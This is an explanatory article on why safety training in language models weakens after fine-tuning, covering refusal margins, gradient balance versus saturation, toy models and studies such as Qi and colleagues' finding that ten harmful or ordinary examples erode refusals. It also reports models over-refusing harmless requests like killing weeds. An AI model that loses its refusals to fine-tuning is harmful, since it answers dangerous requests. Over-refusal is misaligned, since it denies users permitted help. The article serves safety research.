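# Opposing gradients behind stable safety behaviour, and why fine-tuning can undo it

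## How safety behaviour is trained, and how fine-tuning weakens it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Before releasing one as a chat assistant, developers usually give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to behave acceptably in other ways. Companies and researchers then often fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a small dataset of their own to suit it to a use such as medicine or customer support. Since 2023, many experiments have found that fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often, even when the new data contain nothing harmful and no refusals (benign fine-tuning).

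Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour. Refusals may be stable only because opposing pressures from the training data cancel out, so that a little new data on one side is enough to upset the balance.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The network is trained on billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its weights, the numbers that determine its output, are adjusted to predict each next token. The resulting base model has no particular habit of refusing, because most of the text it learned from answers questions or continues without a refusal.

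In supervised fine-tuning, the second stage, developers train the model to reproduce example answers to example prompts. For safety, they pair harmful requests with refusals. For *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a set of roughly 10,000 examples, with harmful prompts from an existing collection and refusals that GPT-4o wrote. After training on it, their versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gave no unsafe answers to the harmful test prompts.

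Preference training usually follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt with a judgement about which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to these judgements and train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

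*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that these stages all work by changing the data the model trains on. None of them puts a rule about refusing into the network. The data train the model in more than one direction, because it has to refuse some requests and help with many others, including harmless ones that look alarming.

### A refusal as a probability

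At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The first token of a reply to a harmful request strongly affects what follows. "Sorry" tends to lead into a refusal and "Sure" into an answer. Guo and colleagues therefore define the refusal margin as the highest score among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest score among a set of compliance tokens.

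Suppose "Sorry" scores 5 and "Sure" scores 3. The margin is 2, and "Sorry" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely, or 88% against 12% if we ignore all other tokens. Now let fine-tuning shrink the margin to 0.5. "Sorry" falls to 62%, but a system that always picks the likeliest token still refuses every time. At a margin of −0.5 the same system complies every time. (The first token isn't the whole story, of course: a reply can open with an apology and then answer anyway.)

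### Loss, gradient and learning rate

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing. In supervised fine-tuning that number, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer, added up over the dataset:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

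The gradient $g$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It has one entry per weight. Training steps the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta g$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step normally uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset.

An example that the model already fits has almost no influence on training, because the push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.9 when the token has probability 0.1 and 0.01 when it has probability 0.99. In benign fine-tuning, the loss also contains no term for refusals, so if a step that improves the new task also lowers the refusal margin, nothing in the training counteracts the drop.

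Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources than changing every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns an addition to a weight matrix that is the product of two thin matrices, $W' = W + BA$ (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). The shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$ is the rank $r$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full training can alter 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. LoRA therefore restricts the directions in which the matrix can move, but does not by itself keep the movement small.

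### Curvature

The gradient is the slope of the loss at one point, and curvature is how quickly that slope changes as the weights move. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its loss on refusal data is $25a^2 + 0.25b^2$. At $a=b=0$ the gradient is zero, so training on this data would leave the weights unchanged. Moving $a$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.25, but moving $b$ by the same amount raises it by only 0.0025. Fine-tuning therefore damages refusal far more if it moves $a$ than if it moves $b$ equally far. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, contains these curvatures (50 and 0.5 in the example), but computing it for a large network takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use the Fisher matrix instead. Guo and colleagues compute a version of it by multiplying the gradient $g_i$ of each example's log-probability by its own transpose and averaging the results: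 $F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$. Four examples with gradients $(10,0)$, $(-10,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ have an average gradient of zero, but their Fisher matrix has 50 and 0.5 on its diagonal because squaring the gradients stops them from cancelling. The largest eigenvalue of either matrix gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks were known to lose old skills long before anyone trained one to refuse requests. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the addition facts that involve the number one, and then those that involve two. As the network learned the second set, it rapidly lost the first, even though the two sets did not contradict each other. The network used the same weights for both sets, and once the old sums were no longer in the training data, nothing stopped training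 from changing the weights they relied on.

A network trained on something new can rapidly lose an earlier skill. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, though it is now more commonly called catastrophic forgetting. The loss of refusal after benign fine-tuning fits this pattern, with refusal as the earlier skill, but the resemblance does not prove that the mechanism is the same.

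### How researchers measure the damage

The usual measure is the attack success rate: the share of harmful test prompts that a judge finds the model answered unsafely. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of prompts,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}[\text{judge finds the reply to } x \text{ unsafe}]$$

The "attack" may be just a plain request. The method of judging replies varies a good deal. Guo and colleagues have another language model, GPT-4o mini, judge each reply. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler test for one set of prompts, counting an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the usual refusal patterns. They also use a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark that labels each reply as a refusal or a successful attack.

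These choices can change the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then replied to harmful prompts with a single letter. An automated judge marked many of those replies as unsafe, although a single letter provides no harmful information. Results also depend on the prompts. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) found that the same medically fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 refused 79.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another standard set. A change within one study, with the judge and prompts held fixed, is therefore more informative than a comparison of raw rates across studies.

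### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with an experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used two leading chat models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat to be safe with instruction tuning and repeated rounds of RLHF. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on either a few explicitly harmful examples or ordinary public datasets, and compared its replies to harmful requests before and after.

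The test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. None of the requests appeared in the harmful training data. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, a strict form of attack success rate, was the share of replies that scored 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2 Chat 7B, before → after |
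|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) for each dataset. They kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after fine-tuning.

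Ten harmful examples, or five gradient steps, were enough to weaken Llama 2's safety training, which had used thousands or millions of data points. The lower rows are more surprising, because fine-tuning on Alpaca is meant to make the assistant more useful and gives the model no reason to stop refusing. The damage there was smaller. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made it worse, while extra epochs did not reliably do so. In both models, refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests.

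Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the benign case, catastrophic forgetting and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not try to decide between them. Several of them went further in a policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), where they wrote that fine-tuning adds no new undesirable behaviour but removes guardrails, exposing behaviour that was already there. Their evidence is that models trained on as few as ten harmful examples went on to answer kinds of request absent from those examples. So few examples could hardly have taught the models everything they then did, which suggests that they already had the ability. But the evidence leaves open whether the training removed the refusals or added a general habit of complying that outweighs them.

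### Does it still happen?

The original experiment can't be repeated on the same model after OpenAI shuts down GPT-3.5 Turbo and the models fine-tuned from it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the shutdown date as 23 October 2026, and existing customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

The effect persists in newer open models. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 on harmless data for one epoch with LoRA, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused fewer harmful requests than before. The subject of the data made a large difference. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, whereas training on Dolly, one of the datasets from 2023, lowered it by between 26 and 44 points. Training on code barely lowered Qwen3's refusal rate but lowered that of Llama 3.2 by 64.5 points.

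The training method also matters. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Training with LoRA on 100 examples instead lowered the rate to 2.4%, but training with LoRA on 5,000 raised it to 44.8%. The full-training run also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it damaged more than refusals.

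Other papers from 2026 found the same effect in different settings. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reported that training on 5,000 real customer-support exchanges cut strong refusals from 42.6% to single digits, averaged over several models. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that training on harmless data in nine languages raised compliance with adversarial prompts as much as fourfold. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* examined 100 models and found the changes in safety unpredictable.

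Fine-tuning commonly weakens safety behaviour, but not inevitably. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety worsen in the first epoch or two and then improve, and by the fifth epoch their two 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as they had been at the start. The Seth, Guo and Vishnubhotla studies all used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

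### Agreement or cancellation?

Before fine-tuning, the models in these experiments mostly refused well, but the experimenters could infer little from this about how much refusal would survive. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a general reason to expect this. Two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in different ways, and then behave differently on new inputs.

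Two models that refuse the same test prompts at the same rate could differ in why their training settled. Training settles when the total gradient is close to zero. This happens if the model already fits every source of data, so that none of them pushes it to change (saturation). It also happens if the refusal data and the helpfulness data still push hard, but equally and in opposite directions (gradient balance). In that second case, fine-tuning on a dataset like Alpaca would add to the push from the helpfulness data. Did the refusals of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo depend on saturation or on gradient balance?

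## How opposing gradients can cancel behind a steady output

The total gradient is close to zero in both saturated and balanced models, so measuring it can't distinguish which kind a safety-trained model is. To find out, researchers have to split the training data into sources, such as refusal data and helpfulness data, and compute the gradient of each separately.

### Where training comes to rest

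Suppose developers train a model on several sources of data at once. Source $k$ has its own loss $L_k$ and a mixing weight $w_k$, for instance its share of the examples. Training lowers the weighted sum

$$L(\theta)=\sum_k w_k L_k(\theta)$$

and comes to rest at a point $\theta^*$ where the weighted gradients add up to zero:

$$\sum_k w_k\, g_k(\theta^*) = 0, \qquad g_k = \nabla L_k$$

The condition requires only that the weighted gradients sum to zero. Two sources can satisfy it through gradient balance, with weighted gradients such as (3, −1) and (−3, 1), or through saturation, where both gradients are (0, 0).

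The gradients have to cancel only across data that are in training at the same time. Chat models are trained in several stages, and by the end of safety training the pretraining text is usually no longer in use. The gradient on that text may be large and uncancelled, but the weights can still be steady because no training step uses it.

Real training also rarely stops where the total gradient is exactly zero. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) points to evidence that the weights of deep networks often oscillate indefinitely. Lipton (2016) observed in *Stuck in a What?* that the weights can still move a long way through flat regions after the loss has levelled off. A researcher would therefore look for a total gradient that is small compared with its parts.

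### How the resting point moves when the mix changes

Now let the developers raise the mixing weight of source $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The new resting point $\theta(\varepsilon)$ has to satisfy

$$\sum_k w_k\, g_k(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, g_j(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiate this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon = 0$. The sum changes because $\theta$ moves, and it does so at the rate $H\, d\theta/d\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the whole weighted loss. The added term contributes $g_j$. Together they must stay at zero, so

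$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} g_j$$

*RelatIF* (2020) derives the formula in the same way for a single training example, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) credits it to Cook and Weisberg (1982). The formula is the basis of influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model's output.

By the chain rule, increasing source $j$'s mixing weight changes the refusal margin $m$ at the rate $-\nabla m^\top H^{-1} g_j$. A source with a large gradient can therefore change refusals a lot, but only if it shifts the model's weights in a direction that affects the margin. The shift is larger where curvature is low. If the whole loss has curvatures of 50 and 0.5 along two weights, a source with gradient (1, 1) moves the resting point a hundred times as far along the second weight as along the first. If a source's gradient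 is zero and the curvature is positive, changing its mixing weight does not move the resting point.

A fine-tuning dataset is a source that had zero weight in the original mix, so the formula would apply if developers added a little of it to that mix. Ordinary fine-tuning drops all the old sources at once, which is too large a change for a formula about small changes to describe where the model ends up.

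The formula also assumes a strictly convex loss, as *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) points out, and neural networks don't have one. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues away from an optimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) replaces the Hessian with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ approximates the curvature and the constant $\lambda$ keeps nearly flat directions from producing enormous shifts. With a very large $\lambda$, the curvature no longer matters and the estimate depends only on how well two gradients line up.

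### Pareto stationarity

The same condition arises in another form in multi-task learning, where researchers train one network on several tasks together. In *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, Sener and Koltun (2018) argue that a weighted sum of losses makes sense only if the tasks don't compete, which they say is rarely true. They look instead for Pareto optimal solutions, meaning those for which no other solution does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

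Every Pareto optimal point is also Pareto stationary, which means that for some numbers $\alpha_k \ge 0$ adding up to 1,

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\, g_k = 0$$

(Sener and Koltun add a condition for weights that belong to one task only.) Dividing the mixing weights by their total gives numbers of this kind, so every resting point of the weighted loss is Pareto stationary. If no choice of $\alpha_k$ gives zero, the shortest vector among the combinations gives a direction that improves all the tasks at once.

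When training has settled, opposing gradients mean that, to first order, no small step helps one source without hurting another, so they aren't a sign that training went wrong. But Pareto stationarity also holds when every gradient is zero, so it can't distinguish balanced gradients from saturation. It guarantees neither Pareto optimality nor a good compromise. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a Pareto solution may be unacceptable on a critical task. For example, a model that refuses only half of all harmful requests could be a Pareto solution.

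### A balanced model with one parameter

A model with a single parameter shows what a balance would look like from outside. Let it answer one fixed prompt by refusing with probability $p$ or complying with probability $1-p$, where

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logit $z$ is the only thing that training can change. With just two possible replies, it equals the refusal margin.

Suppose 90% of the training labels for this prompt are "refuse" and 10% are "comply". The loss and its gradient are

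$$L(z) = -0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)$$

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -0.9(1-p) + 0.1p = p - 0.9$$

Training settles at $p = 0.9$, or $z = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. There, the "refuse" labels still pull $z$ up with a strength of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the "comply" labels pull it down with an equal strength of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

If the model always gives its most likely reply, none of this is visible. The model refuses every time whether the "refuse" share is 60%, where the logit settles at 0.41, or 51%, where it settles at 0.04. At 49%, the logit settles at −0.04 and the model complies every time.

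If the mixing weight of the "comply" labels rises from 0.10 to 0.11, $z$ falls only slightly. The labels' gradient at rest, before weighting, is 0.9 and the curvature is $p(1-p) = 0.09$, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.01 × 0.9/0.09 = 0.10. The exact fall is 0.095. A tenth more compliance data thus uses up less than a twentieth of the margin, and the "comply" labels would need nine times their original weight to bring $z$ to zero. Balanced gradients alone therefore don't make refusals fragile, since a small change in the mix tips the model only if the two labels' weights were already close to equal.

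Removing the "refuse" labels leaves the "comply" pull of 0.09 unopposed, so $z$ keeps falling for as long as training lasts. In this model, dropping the old safety data does far more harm than adding a little new data.

### Saturation

Now give the same model nothing but "refuse" labels, start it at $z = 0$, and set the learning rate to 1. Treat training as continuous, with one unit of time for roughly one step. The logit climbs at the rate

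$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 1-p = \frac{1}{1+e^z}$$

which has the solution $z + e^z = t + 1$. After 1,000 units, $z$ is about 6.9 and the remaining pull is about 0.001.

If the developers then reverse all the labels to "comply", the logit falls at the rate $p$. Starting from $z_0$, it reaches zero after $z_0 + 1 - e^{-z_0}$ units. The saturated model takes 7.9 units, even though its refusals took 1,000 units to build, and the balanced model takes 3.1.

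| | Balanced: 90% "refuse" labels | Saturated: only "refuse" labels, 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Probability of refusing | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| Upward pull from "refuse" labels | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Downward pull from "comply" labels | 0.09 | none |
| Time to reach zero once all labels are "comply" | 3.1 | 7.9 |

The reversal takes longer in the saturated model only because it starts from a higher logit. If the all-"refuse" run is stopped after about 10 units, when $z$ is also 2.2, it too takes 3.1 units to reverse. So the speed of a reversal doesn't show whether opposing data held the logit in place. Qi and colleagues weakened Llama 2's refusals with five gradient steps, which is consistent with either state.

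The gradient of each source at rest distinguishes the balanced state from the saturated one, but only if it is measured on data that the model trained on. A new "comply" example has a large gradient in both models, 0.9 in the balanced one and 0.999 in the saturated one, because any example that contradicts a confident model does. A large gradient from the fine-tuning data is therefore not evidence of a hidden balance.

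The slow climb in the saturated case is a general result for simple classifiers. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved it for data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, using the logistic loss and no penalty on large weights. The weights grow forever in proportion to $\log t$, while the loss falls roughly as $1/t$. In the one-parameter model, ten times as much training therefore adds only about 2.3 to the logit, and only about 2.3 units to the time that a reversal takes. The proof covers deep networks only in a restricted setting, so it doesn't predict how large the margin of a real chat model will be. But it does suggest why very long safety training might add little protection even without any opposing data.

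### When a balance dissolves

In the one-parameter model, the labels contradict each other because the same prompt sometimes requires a refusal and sometimes an answer. Real refusal and helpfulness datasets mostly contain different prompts, and a network that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt can fit both datasets.

Opposing gradients can cancel along one parameter but not another. Let the logit for refusing be $b + c$ on harmful prompts and $b - c$ on harmless ones, where $b$ is a general tendency to refuse and $c$ is the model's ability to discriminate. Suppose 90% of the examples are harmful and labelled "refuse", and 10% are harmless and labelled "comply". At $b = 2.2$ and $c = 0$, the weighted gradients in $(b, c)$ are (−0.09, −0.09) for the harmful prompts and (0.09, −0.09) for the harmless ones. The $b$ components cancel, but the $c$ components are both negative, so training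 raises $c$. Both losses then fall, and the model ends up saturated.

A balance lasts only if the labels really do contradict each other or if the network lacks a feature that separates the prompts. (The cosine between these two gradients is exactly zero, although they oppose each other completely along $b$. One number for a whole network can hide a conflict in some of its weights.)

### Paired outliers in trained networks

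Temporary balances like this occur in real networks. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the whole training set for every step so that randomness from small batches would not obscure the effect. After each step, they found the training images whose loss had risen or fallen most and sorted them by eye. These images often formed pairs of groups that shared a striking feature but had different labels.

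In one pair the feature was a blue sky. Most CIFAR-10 images with a bright blue background show planes, but some show birds or other things. If the network raises the probability of "plane" whenever it detects sky, its loss falls on the planes and rises on the other sky images. Early in training it can detect sky but not the subtler differences between a bird and a plane. Its predicted probability of "plane" therefore settles at roughly the share of planes among sky images, just as the one-parameter model settles at 0.9.

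Rosenfeld and Risteski describe this state as a narrow valley in the loss, with the two groups' gradients pushing from opposite sides. During training, the network amplifies the features it uses, so the same small change in its weights has a larger effect and the valley gets steeper. Eventually the training steps are too large for the valley. One step makes "plane" more likely for every image with sky and the next reverses this, so the two groups' losses swing in opposite directions by growing amounts. The groups are so small that these swings barely affect the overall loss at first, but later it spikes. The network then either relies less on sky or jumps to a different region of weight space.

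To test this account, they passed a plain sky-coloured block through the network during training. The network's predictions for the block first converged, then oscillated between "plane" and other classes. Afterwards, its internal response to the block slowly shrank. When they trained another network with a very small learning rate, its predictions did not oscillate and its response to such features kept growing.

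The pattern recurred in other image networks and with random batches of 128 images, though the paired groups no longer alternated at every step. Rosenfeld and Risteski also found it in text while training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on web pages. In one pair of opposing groups, a colon comes before a line break in some passages and before the word "the" in others. A second pair differed in whether the full stop comes before or after a closing quotation mark. Opposition was also common on a smaller scale. In the image experiments, performance worsened on about half of the training points at each step, even as the average improved.

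These experiments show that large opposing gradients can cancel inside a trained network while the overall loss looks steady. They are weaker evidence about refusals. Sorting images by eye leaves room for judgement, and Rosenfeld and Risteski don't claim a complete explanation. The gradients also stopped cancelling because the steps became too long for the curvature, while the data stayed the same. In fine-tuning, the concern is that the data changes.

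The one-parameter model shows that a balance can be very sensitive to step size without being any more sensitive to the data mix. Let the logit be $z = xw$, where $x$ is the size of a feature and $w$ is the weight that training changes. The curvature at rest is $0.09x^2$, and gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. This limit is about 22 for $x = 1$ and 0.22 for $x = 10$. In both cases the logit rests at 2.2, and a given change in the mix shifts it by the same amount.

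Safety training could well contain pairs like the sky images. For example, a question about killing a frozen computer process and a request for help killing a person share a word but need opposite replies. Rosenfeld and Risteski did not look for such pairs in safety training.

### Cancellation between tokens

In the pretraining of language models, cancellation seems to be the normal state. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and asked why the loss falls quickly at first and then abruptly slows down. They measured how far the changes in loss on individual tokens, $\Delta\ell_i$, cancel each other:

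$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}$$

$D$ is 0 if all tokens improve together and 1 if the gains and losses cancel completely. They applied a similar measure to the gradients, one weight at a time. The balanced one-parameter model scores 1 on that measure, and the saturated one scores 0.

Around the slowdown, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. That alone makes overall progress ten times slower, because only 5% of the movement still counts towards the total, where 50% did before. The individual changes also shrank, but this accounted for only a factor of 1.5. Mircea and colleagues call the result zero-sum learning, since the model can then improve on some tokens only by getting worse on others. They also considered whether the steps had simply become too long for an increasingly steep loss, as in the image experiments, but the loss became flatter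 during the slowdown. (Computing a gradient for every token was too expensive, so they used a proxy for the gradient measurements.)

Some of this opposition is unavoidable. The same opening words continue differently in different documents, so no single prediction can fit them all, and when a model has learned the right probabilities, the gradients from the different continuations balance. These experiments used only tokens from ordinary web text, so cancellation among those tokens gives no reason to think that refusal data as a whole oppose helpfulness data as a whole.

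### Gradient noise

A much larger body of measurements concerns the gradient noise scale, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, introduced to predict how large a training batch is worth using. In its simple form it is

$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

where $G$ is the average gradient and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the gradients of single examples, added up over all weights. If the noise scale is high, single examples differ greatly and averaging more of them gives a better step. Beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, larger batches bring much less benefit. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls.

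*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the noise scale in 433 training runs, including 178 with GPT-style models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. In the language models it reached up to about a million tokens. Taken at face value, a noise scale of a million tokens means that a typical token's gradient is about a thousand times as long as the average gradient, so nearly all of it cancels out in the average. Models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss. The learning rate mattered more, changing the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten in one comparison.

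The noise scale is a less dependable guide to the critical batch size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They took saved copies of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo language models from different points in pretraining, continued training each copy with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest that did not noticeably worsen the loss. This critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. Aach and colleagues also found that it underestimates the critical size for language models, though by less. One possible reason is that the simple formula assumes equal curvature in every direction.

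Even a perfect measurement of noise would be weak evidence of conflict between refusal and helpfulness data, because the noise scale doesn't depend on which dataset each example comes from. In the one-parameter model at $p = 0.9$, suppose that all the "refuse" labels come from one dataset and all the "comply" labels from another. The variance across examples is 0.09, the average gradient is zero, and the noise scale is infinite. If we shuffle the examples so that each dataset contains 90% "refuse" and 10% "comply" labels, all three values stay the same, but each dataset's own gradient becomes zero and the datasets no longer conflict.

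Gradients can be noisy without opposing one another. If a thousand examples have gradients of length 1, all at right angles to one another, their noise scale is 999, yet a small training step on one example does no harm to the others. A better test for opposition is to train on one example and measure how the loss on another changes. *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues) does roughly this for many pairs of training examples. For refusals, we would have to compare the average gradient of the safety data with the average gradient of the rest of the data, at the point where training stopped.

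### Competing activations

Parts of a network can also work against each other outside training, while the network produces a single reply. The opposing quantities are then activations, the numbers the network computes from a prompt, rather than gradients.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compared the outputs of transformer components with a direction in the activations that is associated with refusing. Transformers, the usual design for language models, alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The MLPs pushed towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts. Several attention heads did the same on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones their contribution was around zero or negative. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee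 and colleagues (2025) describe something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features that respond to familiar names suppress a default refusal to answer.

Such findings don't establish gradient balance, because components can oppose each other when the training gradients don't, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the MLPs add 9 to a refusal logit and attention subtracts 2.1. The total is 6.9, so the model refuses with a probability of 0.999. If every training label for that prompt was "refuse", the gradient on the logit is only 0.001 in size, and no label pushes the logit down. Conversely, a single component could produce a logit of 2.2 with nothing working against it, while the labels split 90 to 10 in favour of refusal. That logit gives a refusal probability of about 0.9, which matches the labels, so their opposing gradients cancel.

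Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, studied models that can answer a question either from memory or by copying from the prompt. They could switch a model from one to the other by adding vectors to its activations, and inducing copying was easier than restoring recall. Because they didn't retrain the model, the result shows how easily its current computation can be switched, but not how far new training data would move its weights.

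## The view that safety is a balance between competing data

One explanation for fragile refusals is that they depend on a literal balance between opposing gradients. On this view, some of a chat model's training data push it towards answering and some push it towards refusing, and it refuses harmful requests as long as the push towards refusing is stronger. Fine-tuning adds to the push towards answering or drops the refusal data, and the model stops refusing. Researchers have looked for the source of the push towards answering in the helpfulness data that developers use alongside refusals in post-training (all the training after pretraining), and in the pretraining text, which is vastly larger than any safety dataset.

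### Helpfulness data and harmlessness data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that helpfulness and refusal data can oppose each other. It uses two separate sets of human judgements. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a language model for help with a task and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues then trained preference models, which supply the reward in RLHF, on these judgements.

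A preference model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Random guessing gets half of the pairs right, so a score well below half means that the model has learned a real pattern, but one that picks the wrong reply on the other set. When someone asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, the detailed reply is more helpful and the refusal is more harmless. A model that has learned to reward detail will consistently get such pairs wrong. For that model, a training step on one set would probably raise the loss on the other, which is gradient conflict.

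Training on both sets together removed most of the conflict. Preference models trained on the mixture favoured help where it was appropriate and polite refusals where it wasn't. Larger preference models were more accurate on both sets at once and much less sensitive to the proportions of the mix. We would expect this from the earlier two-parameter example if larger networks are better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. RLHF lowered small models' scores on a wide range of tests, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

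Bai and colleagues varied the data mix while training preference models. If chat models behave like preference models, changing the mix should affect larger ones less. But the experiment did not test what happens when a finished assistant is trained on more helpfulness data.

### Changing the share of safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested different mixes on language models. They took 20,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, or 0.5% to 9% of the total. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe reply, usually a refusal, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mix with LoRA. Because they started from pretrained models and trained on both kinds of data at once, the experiment compares where training ends up under different mixes, which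 is also what the resting-point formula describes.

Adding about 3% safety examples (a few hundred) made the models substantially safer, with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. With larger amounts, the models started to refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds.

LLaMA learned to refuse even though 97% of its examples rewarded answering, so the two kinds of example can't have been competing over a single tendency to refuse. In the one-parameter model, 3% "refuse" labels would put the logit at $\ln(0.03/0.97) \approx -3.5$, and the model would comply every time. The network must have been separating most of the prompts, even though adding refusals reduces unsafe answers and increases needless refusals, which looks like a balance.

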